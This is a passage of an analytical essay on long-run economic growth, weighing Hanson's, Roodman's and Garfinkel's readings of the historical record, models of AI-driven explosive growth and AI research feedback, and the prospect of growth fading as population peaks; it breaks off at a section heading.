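Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divided two million years of world output into hunting, farming and industry. In his model, each mode grows exponentially until a faster one takes over. Output doubles about every 224,000 years in the hunting mode, 909 years in farming and 6.3 years in industry. The world economy as a whole has never sustained a 6.3-year doubling time. In the model, this is because industry complements farming, so the slower growth of farming holds back the total.

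Hanson asked what the next mode would look like if it resembled the earlier ones. Farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. A similar jump from industry's doubling time of 6.3 years would give a doubling time of nine to sixteen days.

Hanson also found that each mode multiplied world output by a few hundred. In Roodman's series, output grew about a hundredfold between 1820 and 2019, so one or two more doublings would bring the industrial mode to a few hundredfold as well. At recent growth rates that would take 20 to 50 years, which is roughly why Hanson thought a new mode might appear within a century.

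According to the abstract, the pattern "weakly suggests" this. The caution is justified, because there have been only two transitions between modes and any pattern in them may be a coincidence. The forecast also changed a lot while Hanson was working on it. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), an early announcement of the work, put the next doubling time at between one month and four years. Doubling every four years means growth of 19% a year, which is below the 30% threshold for explosive growth. By contrast, with a doubling time of two weeks, growth of a few hundredfold would be over in about four months.

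Roodman also objects to Hanson's model on theoretical grounds. It specifies output as a function of time, with no mechanism by which the state of the economy determines how fast it grows. Taken literally, it implies that the seeds of the Industrial Revolution already existed two million years ago and took that long to become visible.

### A single industrial break

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel examines the evidence for steady acceleration and finds very little. He thinks the data are just as consistent with a single change in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, when some barrier to growth disappeared or some new feedback began.

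Much of his case is about the quality of the data. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. The estimates for later periods are better but still too rough for the purpose. On the standard figures, world population rose from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so growth sped up from about 0.04% a year before the year 1 to 0.06% after it. If the true figure for the year 1 was 250 million, growth would not have sped up. That figure is well within HYDE's 75% error margin for that year.

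Roodman tested whether errors in the data affect his results. He lowered all his GWP figures by an amount that grew with their uncertainty, and then raised them in the same way. The median explosion date moved only to 2050 and 2043, respectively. But this test shifts all the ancient figures in the same direction. It doesn't show what happens if the figure for the year 1 is too low while the figures around it are about right, which is the kind of error that could create a false acceleration.

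Another problem is that he had estimates of income per person for only a few dates, and assumed that between them it rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows average income falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death killed so many workers.

Garfinkel also ran his own regressions on the standard population data, starting in 10,000 BCE and adding one observation at a time. The estimate of the exponent $b$ was not significantly above zero until about 1750. With data up to 1700, the plausible range was about −0.2 to 0.5. When he gave more weight to longer intervals, $b$ became significantly positive, but mainly because of a single growth rate, for 10,000 to 5000 BCE. Without that growth rate, $b$ was again not significant until around the Industrial Revolution.

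Including the modern data produces a clearly positive exponent, but Garfinkel points out that a single jump in growth would do so too. Suppose an economy grows at a constant 0.1% until it reaches some threshold, and at a constant 2% from then on. If we compare its growth at a size of 10 with its growth at a size of 1,000, the implied exponent is

$$b = \frac{\ln(2/0.1)}{\ln(1000/10)} = 0.65$$

That is higher than Roodman's estimate, yet growth in this economy sped up only once. So a positive exponent over the whole record could come from either one jump or a long acceleration. Telling them apart requires data from before the jump, which are the least reliable.

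### Why a break seems plausible

Garfinkel has other reasons for favouring a break. Most of the economic historians he has read treat the Industrial Revolution as a real change in how growth worked. Robert Allen, for example, argues that expanding trade raised wages in England, where coal was cheap. High wages and cheap coal made it worthwhile to invent machines that saved labour and burned coal, and the technology later spread to other countries.

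The location of the Industrial Revolution is also hard to explain if population drives technology. China had about thirty times as many people as Britain, but economic historians generally think it produced little new technology at the time. More recently, South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of its history, a gap that population can't explain. Bad institutions can hold back growth for decades, so something similar could have been holding it back everywhere before 1800.

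The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended steady acceleration in the discussion that followed. He accepted that the figures for the year 1 were too poor to use, but thought this removed only one piece of evidence. Growth clearly accelerated between 1500 and the twentieth century, when the data are better, and it did so over several centuries, a pattern that three clean exponentials fit badly. He also thought a continuous process was the simpler hypothesis, because a model with separate modes has more constants to adjust.

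Garfinkel replied that nobody should expect a transition to follow clean exponentials. Part of the growth after 1500 came from an ecological accident, when American crops such as maize and potatoes reached Europe and Asia and made poor land productive.

Christiano thought random variation was enough to explain why Britain industrialised first. If the timing of a take-off can easily vary by 500 years, a lead of a few centuries over China needs no special explanation. This is a fair defence of the model, but it makes the model hard to test. Because the model allows the Industrial Revolution to happen almost anywhere, at any time within a millennium, the fact that it happened in Britain around 1800 gives the model little support.

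The two readings may also differ less than they seem to. In the same discussion, the economic historian Anton Howes pointed out that each improvement eventually has diminishing returns, as when tractors have replaced ploughs on every farm that can use them. Growth looks smooth when many improvements arrive close together, and stagnant when they are far apart. Major changes can also take a long time to show up in the totals. A great advance in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have affected world output, because nearly everyone worked in farming.

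### Does the exponent have to be 1?

Roodman's main reply was that Garfinkel had tested the wrong claim. Garfinkel spent much of his essay on whether the growth rate was proportional to the size of the economy, as in Kremer's model, which requires the exponent $B$ to be 1. But any positive exponent makes output reach infinity at a finite date, so the question is whether $B$ is greater than 0.

Garfinkel agreed that this was the more important question and that his essay had confused the two questions. His regressions don't settle either one. The range of −0.2 to 0.5 for data up to 1700 rules out Kremer's 1, but it includes zero and overlaps with the range around Roodman's 0.55. The record before industrialisation is therefore compatible both with no acceleration and with nearly as much as Roodman estimates.

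Roodman also asked for a clearer standard of fit. Any curve will match any data if the errors can take any values, so a proper test must specify how the errors should behave, for instance that they should not all fall on the same side of the curve for a century. Kremer had checked this, but Garfinkel did not address it in his counterexample of a single jump. Garfinkel accepted the criticism, though he doubted that better statistics could make up for such poor data.

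Roodman's own model does poorly by the same standard, since its errors cluster in the nineteenth century and again after 1990. He acknowledged this and said growth may well accelerate in episodes. He also gave substantial weight to the possibility that all the episodes are in the past.

### Would separate jumps make another one unlikely?

Even if growth has moved in jumps, it could jump again. Garfinkel reasoned that because the growth rate has jumped twice, with farming and with industry, a forecaster who knows nothing else should think at least one more jump is more likely than not. But that estimate doesn't specify when the jump would happen, and the chance of one within a century depends on how we count.

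Two jumps in 12,000 years is one every 6,000 years, or a chance of about 1.7% per century. Christiano preferred to count doublings of output, because more happens in a century when the economy is growing quickly. GWP doubled about 15.5 times between 10,000 BCE and 2019, so there was about one jump for every eight doublings. At 3% growth, output doubles a little more than four times in a century, which makes the chance of a jump about 42%.

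The gap between 1.7% and 42% comes entirely from whether we measure time in years or in doublings of output. Counting doublings seems more sensible if discoveries drive the jumps, since people now make far more discoveries in a century than they did in the Stone Age. But we have only two events, and even that count depends on treating farming and industry as single events. World output has doubled about four times since 1950 without another jump. That would happen about 60% of the time at the higher rate, so it is only weak evidence against that rate.

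*Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), includes a similar argument from ignorance. Even if we don't trust any specific explanation of why growth sped up or why it has been roughly constant since 1900, we know that it has sped up a great deal over history, so we should give some probability to its happening again. This is about as much as the long record can support. It is a good reason not to assume that growth will stay at 3%, but it can't be used to predict when growth might speed up.

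### What Karnofsky would change

Karnofsky relied on Roodman's projection when he argued that this could be the most important century. In a later note on Cold Takes, he considers what would follow if the acceleration turned out to be an illusion. He calls the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit with steady acceleration, but says he would drop Roodman's projection and look for a new one if better data decisively showed that they don't fit.

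Karnofsky expects the replacement would still show a good chance of explosive growth this century. His main candidate is Hanson's series of growth modes. Even if the next mode doubled output only every two years and lasted for twenty doublings, more than any mode so far, it would end within forty years. Karnofsky admits there is no strong reason to expect the modes to follow a regular pattern, and calls Hanson's extrapolation a best guess about what happens if they do.

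Two other parts of his argument would be weaker but still hold. One is the theoretical case that certain technologies could restart the feedback between ideas and output. It comes from standard growth models, so it doesn't require the past to have followed the same path. The other is his reply to people who demand extraordinary evidence for any break with constant growth. That reply requires only that growth has changed dramatically before, whether gradually or in jumps.

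This is mostly right, but his fallback is less secure than he suggests. If growth sped up because particular barriers disappeared, such as the dependence on plants and animals for energy, then another jump requires another barrier that people can remove. We can't learn from earlier jumps whether one exists, so the argument then depends almost entirely on the technologies.

### Growth since 2019

Roodman's data end in 2019, so we can compare the years since then with his curve. The table uses the simplified equation, with $B$ at 0.55, output becoming infinite in 2047, and output in 2019 set at 100.

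| Year | Output on the curve | Growth rate on the curve | Output at a steady 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 100 | 6.5% | 100 |
| 2025 | 155 | 8.3% | 119 |
| 2030 | 248 | 10.7% | 138 |
| 2037 | 650 | 18% | 170 |
| 2041 | 1,650 | 30% | 192 |

According to the International Monetary Fund, world output fell by about 3% in 2020, recovered by more than 6% in 2021 and has since grown by a little over 3% a year. By 2025 it was just under a fifth higher than in 2019. That is almost exactly what steady growth of 3% would have produced, and about 23% below the curve. The pandemic explains only part of the gap, because growth in each year after the recovery was also less than half of what the curve requires.

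Yet these six years would barely change the forecast if we kept Roodman's constants. Output of 119 still implies growth of about 7% in his equation, and the explosion moves only from 2047 to about 2050. If we keep his exponent but use the actual growth rate of 3%, the date becomes 2086. If growth then stays at 3%, the date moves a year later every year.

Roodman's low readings since 1990 suggest that the actual growth rate is the better guide for the next decade or two. He thinks it is hard to know whether the slowdown is permanent or a pause of a century or so, and the long record contains pauses of that length. We can soon test the curve for 2047 more clearly. If growth is still about 3% in 2030, output will be little more than half of what the curve requires.

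## Could AI make growth explode this century?

Most people who expect an explosion think AI will restore the feedback between output and ideas that the demographic transition broke. If machines could do the work of researchers and other workers, the economy could again use extra output to expand its workforce, by building machines instead of raising children.

Standard growth models mostly predict explosive growth if machines can do every task. The harder questions are what happens while people still have to do some tasks, and how long that stage lasts.

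### Buying minds with output

If machines can do research and the economy spends a fixed share of its output on them, the number of researchers $L$ in the ideas equation grows in proportion to output.

Machines would also replace other workers. Suppose that output is

$$Y = A\,M^{\alpha}$$

where $M$ is the stock of machines of every kind and $\alpha$ measures how much extra output they bring. If $\alpha$ is 1, doubling the machines doubles output, just as building an exact copy of every factory and office would. The economy keeps investing part of its output, so over the long run $M$ also grows in step with output.

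Now suppose output rises by 1%. In the ideas equation, 1% more research eventually supports technology that is $\lambda/\beta$ per cent better, and 1% more machines raise output by $\alpha$ per cent. Growth therefore accelerates if

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} + \alpha > 1$$

because each rise in output then pays for a larger one. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, state this condition in slightly different notation. They take $\lambda/\beta$ to be about 0.32, from Bloom and colleagues' figures for the US economy, so $\alpha$ has to exceed 0.68.

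In today's economy, capital earns roughly a third of income, which suggests that $\alpha$ is about one third while people still do the rest of the work. The sum is then about 0.65, too low for explosive growth even if research grows as fast as output. Full automation would bring $\alpha$ close to 1 and the sum to about 1.32. The 0.32 already accounts for the difficulty of finding new ideas, so that difficulty would slow the explosion but not prevent it.

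The condition does not show how soon growth would reach 30% a year, so Erdil and Besiroglu made a second calculation. It assumes that technology does not improve and the economy just invests in digital workers and other machines. In their model, growth is proportional to the share of output invested and rises fivefold when the cost of digital workers falls to a tenth.

| Cost of a digital worker | Yearly growth if the economy invests 20% of output |
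|---|---|
| $150,000 | 6% |
| $15,000 | 30% |
| $1,500 | 150% |

Their own estimate was $15,000, exactly at the threshold. It was based on the price of AI chips at the time and a best guess that the human brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second. If the brain performs ten times as many, which they also consider possible, the cost is $150,000.

The $15,000 also looks too low for this purpose. The model treats it as the price of a worker who lasts, but it appears to be the cost of one year's work, because the estimate spreads the price of a chip and its electricity over three years. At $45,000, growth would be about 14%, before any allowance for chips wearing out. Falling prices could close that gap quickly, since the cost of computing was halving about every two and a half years. But the estimate leaves out robots, and digital workers without bodies can only do desk work.

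### Two sets of odds

The best-known early assessment, Tom Davidson's 2021 review for Coefficient Giving, uses the 30% threshold for explosive growth. Davidson gave more than a 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time to cause explosive growth this century, and more than a one-in-three chance that it would cause such growth if it did arrive. Multiplying the two gives his overall estimate of more than 10%.

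The estimates behind the first number varied widely. His earlier comparison with other technologies gave a 15% chance of human-level AI by 2080. A survey of AI researchers gave about a 30% or 60% chance of full automation by then, depending on the wording of the question, and a colleague's draft report gave about a 70% chance of human-level AI.

Economists were far more sceptical. In the most thorough survey that Davidson found, every expert was at least 90% sure that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. However, the survey showed them growth rates only for 1900 to 2000. It didn't mention the longer record or AI. The experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10.

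Two years later, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about even. They use the same threshold but compare each year's output with the highest level ever reached, so a rapid recovery from a disaster doesn't count as explosive growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections and judged most of them unlikely to prevent an explosion. Even odds are consistent with this, because the chance that at least one of several obstacles prevents an explosion can be high even if each is unlikely to. If five independent obstacles each had a 15% chance of preventing an explosion, the chance of avoiding all five would be 44%. They warn that the obstacles are not independent, because several of them depend on how much the tasks still done by people would hold back the rest. Economists have recently focused on this question.

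### The task that machines cannot do

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to "weak links", essential tasks that are hard to replace and so limit output however well everything else works. For example, Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

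Suppose an economy has only two tasks, design and construction, and half of its workers do each. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the amounts of design and construction relative to today, and let output be

$$Y = \frac{2}{1/x_1 + 1/x_2}$$

Today $x_1$, $x_2$ and $Y$ are all 1. If machines double the amount of design, output rises to 1.33. Ten times as much design gives 1.82, and a hundred times as much gives 1.98. With unlimited design the first term vanishes and output is 2. Better design machines can at most double output, because the amount of construction has not changed.

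The designers could then become builders. If they all did and were equally good at it, construction would double and output would reach 4. Output would still be limited, but at a much higher level.

The size of the limit depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. The example uses a value of 0.5. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive a general formula. If a share $s$ of spending goes to tasks that machines then do without limit, output is multiplied by

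$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

The formula holds the other tasks fixed. If the displaced workers and equipment all move to those tasks, output rises by a further factor of $1/(1-s)$. In an economy like the one above, where $s$ is one half, this gives:

| $\sigma$ | Output if designers do nothing else | Output if designers become builders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
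| 0.75 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

Jones and Tonetti use a $\sigma$ of 0.3. Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%. Jones and Tonetti take the cognitive work now done by people to be a third of the economy. If machines did all of it, output would rise by only 18%. If the displaced workers could move to other tasks, the gain would be almost 80%.

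This also partly explains why Jones and Tonetti's estimates differ from those of Erdil and Besiroglu, who calculate that automating 90% of tasks could multiply output by 100 if $\sigma$ is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only a tenfold rise in the same case. Erdil and Besiroglu get the other factor of ten by assuming that all the freed workers and equipment move to the last 10% of tasks, which is optimistic if those tasks need rare skills.

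Growth can be explosive for a while even if the total gain in output is bounded. If output rose a hundredfold within 17 years, growth would average more than 30% a year before slowing. But a total gain of 18% could not produce much of an explosion, however quickly it came.

The right value of $\sigma$ is uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu base theirs on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital, which give a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87. But Jones and Tonetti point out that this isn't the same as the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also change which tasks they give to machines. This flexibility should make the measured numbers higher than $\sigma$, so the range is probably too optimistic as an estimate of $\sigma$. On the other hand, Davidson points out that firms may learn to reorganise their work so that they no longer need the task that machines can't do.

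### An explosion that takes decades

All these calculations compare the economy before and after one round of automation. Jones and Tonetti also simulate what happens as machines keep taking over more tasks, including research.

They start from US history. Since 1950, the productivity of machines has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of people doing the same kinds of tasks. Most of the benefit came from giving machines more tasks to do. If the set of automated tasks in private business had stayed as it was in 1950, the economy would have missed 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023.

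These figures depend on how many tasks machines had taken over by each year, which nobody recorded. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. By its estimates, the automated share was 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", and their paper is still marked preliminary.

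In the first simulation, machines keep improving at the pace typical of private business. Automation produces ideas and ideas speed up automation, but growth rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth.

The second simulation assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth exceeds 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential task. In that case, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at that task.

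The two simulations differ mainly in the strength of the feedback between ideas and output, which is 0.95 in the first and 2.06 in the second. Growth explodes if the feedback is above 1. A small error in the first figure could mean that the true value is above 1, but this would change little for decades, because feedback only slightly above 1 takes centuries to produce an explosion.

*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply by the blogger Bayesian Investor, accepts much of this approach but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. It quotes a figure of 13% for that year from the fastest scenario, presumably in another version of the paper. Bayesian Investor thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Much of the dispute is therefore about when AI will be able to do most tasks, and past economic data provide little evidence about that.

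### Energy, land and permission

Machines could also run short of inputs that investment can't quickly provide, such as energy and land. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the sunlight reaching Earth could supply about a thousand times as much energy as people use now, and that cities and other built-up areas cover less than 2% of habitable land. If the economy needed as much land and energy per unit of output as today, output could grow almost a hundredfold, enough for about 17 years of growth at 30% a year. So these limits wouldn't prevent an explosion, but they would end it quite soon.

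Less obvious bottlenecks may matter more. Davidson lists the time needed to extract and transport materials, run physical experiments and adapt to new inventions. He notes that China's economy grew by 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, so explosive growth of 30% a year would be only about three times as fast. But the comparison makes explosive growth look easier than it would be, because much of China's growth came from catching up with richer countries. Davidson thought it less than 50% likely that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth, but said he had spent very little time on the question.

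Growth could also fall short of 30% a year if automation is slow. A 10,000-fold rise in output from full automation would mean average growth of at least 30% a year only if it took 35 years or less. Over 80 years, growth would average about 12%. Erdil and Besiroglu think the change is likely to take 30 to 40 years at most. They also argue that growth would come late and fast, because the last tasks to be automated are the ones that had been limiting output.

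Governments could forbid much of this. Erdil and Besiroglu think such bans would be hard to maintain for decades, because AI would be so valuable and would become cheaper to train. Their example is Britain, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. People smuggled out machines, blueprints and workers anyway, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s.

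That shows how hard it is to stop a technology from spreading, but a country can more easily slow its own use of one. Laws can deliberately create a weak link by requiring a human doctor or judge. People may also keep control of important decisions because they don't trust AI systems to act as intended. With a quarter of tasks reserved for people and a $\sigma$ of one third, unlimited automation of the rest would raise output only about eightfold, even if all the freed resources moved to the remaining tasks. If that increase took more than eight years, growth would average less than 30% a year.

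Local opposition is already slowing some construction. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that opponents stopped at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Nordhaus's tests

In a 2021 paper, the economist William Nordhaus checked economic data for early signs of a growth explosion. If computers could replace other inputs easily enough to make growth explode, productivity growth should be speeding up and capital should be taking a rising share of income. He concluded that an explosion was not near. Coefficient Giving's review treats this as a reason to doubt that growth will explode before about 2040, but not as evidence about later decades.

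A rising capital share, one of these signs, has since become harder to dismiss. In Jones and Tonetti's data, capital's share of US business income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. By Nordhaus's argument, such a rise should come before an explosion, but weaker competition between firms could also cause it, and growth has not sped up.

Tests like these may also give little warning. AI that can almost replace a researcher adds little to national output, so productivity statistics could look ordinary until shortly before the feedback became strong. The feedback should appear first inside AI research, so it makes sense to look for it there.

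### Is AI speeding up its own progress?

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in the number of researchers or computing power. They want to know whether to expect AI capabilities to improve faster than they have so far, as two members of the team explain in *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

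Their calculation follows one trip around the loop:

1. Better algorithms make AI more capable. When algorithms become twice as efficient, so that a given result needs half the computing power, models gain about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests.
2. More capable AI increases research effort, by making researchers more productive or doing research itself.
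3. More research improves the algorithms. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling the effort eventually doubles efficiency.

The loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points are enough to double research effort, which requires each point to add about 15%.

To estimate the actual figure, they used a survey of engineers at the AI company Anthropic, who said its Claude models made them about four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises research effort by slightly less than 50%, so the acceleration dies out. To reach 15% a point, the engineers would have needed to become more than nine times as productive.

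Even 9% is probably too high as an average. People often overestimate how much AI helps them, and research needs computing power as well as labour. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, those gains would be only 2 to 4% per point.

But the average could hide a recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. In April 2026 its newest model made the better decision 64% of the time, up from 50% for the models of 2025. At OpenAI, the share of research computing power used for AI coding grew a hundredfold in the six months to July. This suggests researchers find AI much more useful than before, though it doesn't measure how much they discover.

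The loop could stay weak for two reasons. Many improvements in algorithms work best in very large models, so progress could stall if computing power stopped growing. AI may also run out of easy improvements. After observers noticed that AI agents were finding only the low-hanging fruit, *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compared an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples.

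METR tested AI agents on a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that people had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. Each further 1% gain in speed took them roughly 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500. Six AI models then worked on the same task with budgets of up to $10,000 and made only small contributions. This is a hard test because many people had already improved the code, but an explosion would require AI to keep finding improvements after the easy ones were gone.

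Forecasters thought a large acceleration was possible but unlikely. In August 2025 METR asked experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests, how likely it was that the combined growth of computing power and algorithmic efficiency would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

### From better AI to more output

Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research might raise GWP only a little. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising code, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. AI can practise endlessly on problems like code optimisation because it is easy to check whether a program runs faster, but there is no such test for running a kindergarten. AI could therefore become far better at mathematics and programming while most jobs changed slowly.

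AI's effect on output looks small so far. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 executives for a 2026 paper, and about nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year.

Economists' calculations from 2024 span a similar range. Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put the gain at 0.7 points. Even the higher figure would leave growth far closer to today's rate than to 30%.

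World output is growing by a little over 3% a year, and US income per person by roughly 2%, about its average since 1870. The computer-industry simulation projected US growth of 4.2% in 2020 and rising, so its timetable is already wrong, although a similar acceleration could start later.

### What to watch for

The return on each point of AI capability could show which view is right before growth does. AI companies could measure it by randomly giving some research teams a new model and others the previous one, then comparing their progress. If the gain rose above 15% per point and stayed there as the easy improvements ran out, the feedback loop within AI research would be strong enough to sustain itself. If it stayed well below 15% even after AI was writing nearly all the code, then experiments, computing power or human judgement would be holding research back.

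Spending would help show whether the effect was reaching the wider economy. In the weak-links model, when a task becomes very cheap, its share of total spending falls, as happened with farming. If AI keeps getting cheaper but customers spend a growing share of their money on it, it is either taking over new tasks or replacing people more easily than a $\sigma$ of 0.3 implies. Investors' spending wouldn't count, since they may be paying for an explosion that never happens.

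Surveys of firms could give an answer by about 2029, when executives can compare their productivity gains with the 1.4% they expected. Productivity gains of 10% or more across many industries would be hard to explain if AI helped only with a few narrow tasks.

Growth statistics will take longer. Someone who expects 30% growth by 2040 should expect growth well above 3% by the mid-2030s, so they could be proved wrong fairly soon. But slow growth until then would not show whether machines will eventually do every task. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, the economy grows at almost the same rate for the next 75 years whether machines eventually do every task and growth explodes, or some tasks always need people and growth stays limited.

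## Could growth fade out instead?

If machines can't join the research workforce and the number of human researchers stops growing, the ideas equation predicts that growth will slowly fade. It predicts this even without a disaster or energy shortage, as long as new ideas keep getting harder to find and families keep having about as few children as they do now.

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, lists reasons people have feared stagnation since Malthus, including overpopulation, exhausted resources, a dwindling stock of great inventions and an ageing society. The ideas equation gives reason to fear too few people, rather than too many as Malthus did.

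### From researchers to growth

Let $g$ be the growth rate of technology and $n$ the growth rate of the number of researchers. The ideas equation makes $g$ proportional to $L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$, so $g$ itself changes at the rate

$$\frac{1}{g}\frac{dg}{dt} = \lambda n - \beta g$$

The two terms cancel at the steady rate

$$g = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,n$$

Growth above this level falls towards it, and growth below it rises. If the number of researchers stops growing, the level is zero. Growth then fades along the path

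$$g(t) = \frac{g_0}{1+\beta g_0 t}$$

The growth rate halves after $1/(\beta g_0)$ years and takes twice as long to halve again. Technology keeps improving, but each doubling takes far longer than the one before.

A long run of steady growth is therefore less reassuring than it looks. Growth may have been steady only because the number of researchers kept rising.

### How much harder ideas have become

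In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured research productivity, the growth rate that research achieves divided by the number of researchers. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of computer chip density about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the fall in research productivity at about 6.8% a year, which halves it roughly every ten years.

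Chips are one of the easier fields. Density grew by about 35% a year, so research productivity fell by only about 0.2% for each 1% gain in density. With $\lambda$ at 1, that makes $\beta$ about 0.2, well below the estimates for other industries. But progress was so fast that research still got harder quickly. The equation implies that if the number of chip researchers had stopped growing, the pace of improvement would have halved within about 15 years.

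One field can run out of new ideas while others open up, so Bloom and colleagues also looked at the whole US economy. Their figures give a $\lambda/\beta$ of 0.32, which makes $\beta$ about 3 if $\lambda$ is 1. At that value, an economy whose technology is twice as good as before needs eight times as many researchers to keep growing at the same rate. According to NBER's *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline* (2017), crop yields and medicine also need ever more research spending to keep improving.

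### A fade in numbers

Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 2.5, so $\lambda/\beta$ is 0.4. If the number of researchers has been growing by 4% a year for a long time, technology grows by 1.6% a year. Now suppose researcher growth falls to zero, either at once or in a straight line over fifty years.

| Years since the fall began | Growth of technology, sudden fall | Growth of technology, gradual fall |
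|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 75 | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 0.4% |

If growth in the number of researchers falls suddenly, technology takes 116 years to double, up from 43, and the next doubling takes more than 650 years. A gradual fall is more realistic, but technological progress takes much longer to slow noticeably, because the number of researchers still grows 2.7-fold before it levels off.

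Either fall could take decades to notice. Suppose income per person rises in step with technology, and yearly growth varies randomly around its trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. Income then takes about 30 years to drop more than two standard deviations below the old trend after the sudden fall, and about 60 years after the gradual one. Twenty years into the gradual fall, income is only 1.4% below the old trend. After thirty years it is 4% below, which is about as much as a bad recession lowers it.

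### When will population stop growing?

The number of researchers can keep growing for a while after population stops growing, but not forever. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the chance that world population peaks this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century* reports that the UN's central projection peaks in the mid-2080s and then falls only slightly, to 10.2 billion by 2100. Women now have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990.

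Each recent edition has lowered the path, as Voronoi, a data chart site, shows. Two rival projections from 2026 put the population peak much sooner. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie, in *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand as global population could peak* (2026), warns of a peak as early as 2053. Researchers at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, expect one around 2056, according to an Axios report that RZN.info (2026) relays.

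| Projection | Peak population | Date of peak |
|---|---|---|
| UN, 2019 edition | 10.9 billion in 2100, still growing | after 2100 |
| UN, 2022 edition | 10.4 billion | 2086 |
| UN, 2024 edition | just under 10.3 billion | 2084 |
| American Enterprise Institute | about 9 billion | about 2056 |
| Wood Mackenzie | 8.9 billion | 2053 |

The think tank's researchers believe that the world's birth rate probably fell below replacement, the level at which each generation replaces itself, for the first time in 2026. The population would still grow for about thirty years because so many people are now reaching childbearing age. But not all rival projections are lower than the UN's. The US Census Bureau expects up to 10.23 billion people by 2060, nearly the UN's peak and 25 years earlier.

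Some recent birth counts suggest that the UN's projections are too high. Turkey registered 895,374 births in 2025, while the UN projected about 1,046,000 for 2026, the Turkish newspaper Sözcü reports in *Doğum oranında Hindistan Çin'e fark attı*. The registered count is 14% lower, but one country is weak evidence about the world total.

This dispute matters less for the ideas equation than it seems. Going from today's 8.3 billion people to 10.3 billion adds 24%. If the same share of people did research, that would add as many researchers as about five and a half years of 4% annual growth in their number. A peak of 9 billion would add about two years' worth. In both cases, nearly all future growth in research would have to come from a larger share of people doing it, or from machines.

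The economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue in *After the Spike* (2025) that population will not level off at its peak. Nothing automatically brings the birth rate back to replacement, and while it stays below that level, each generation is smaller than the last. If women averaged 1.5 children, each generation would be nearly 30% smaller, or a decline of about 1% a year. Spears and Geruso think this would be a loss for those who remain, because people benefit from each other's discoveries. They want population to stabilise instead. They also doubt that the decline would help the climate much, because it would come too late.

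### What a shrinking population does to growth

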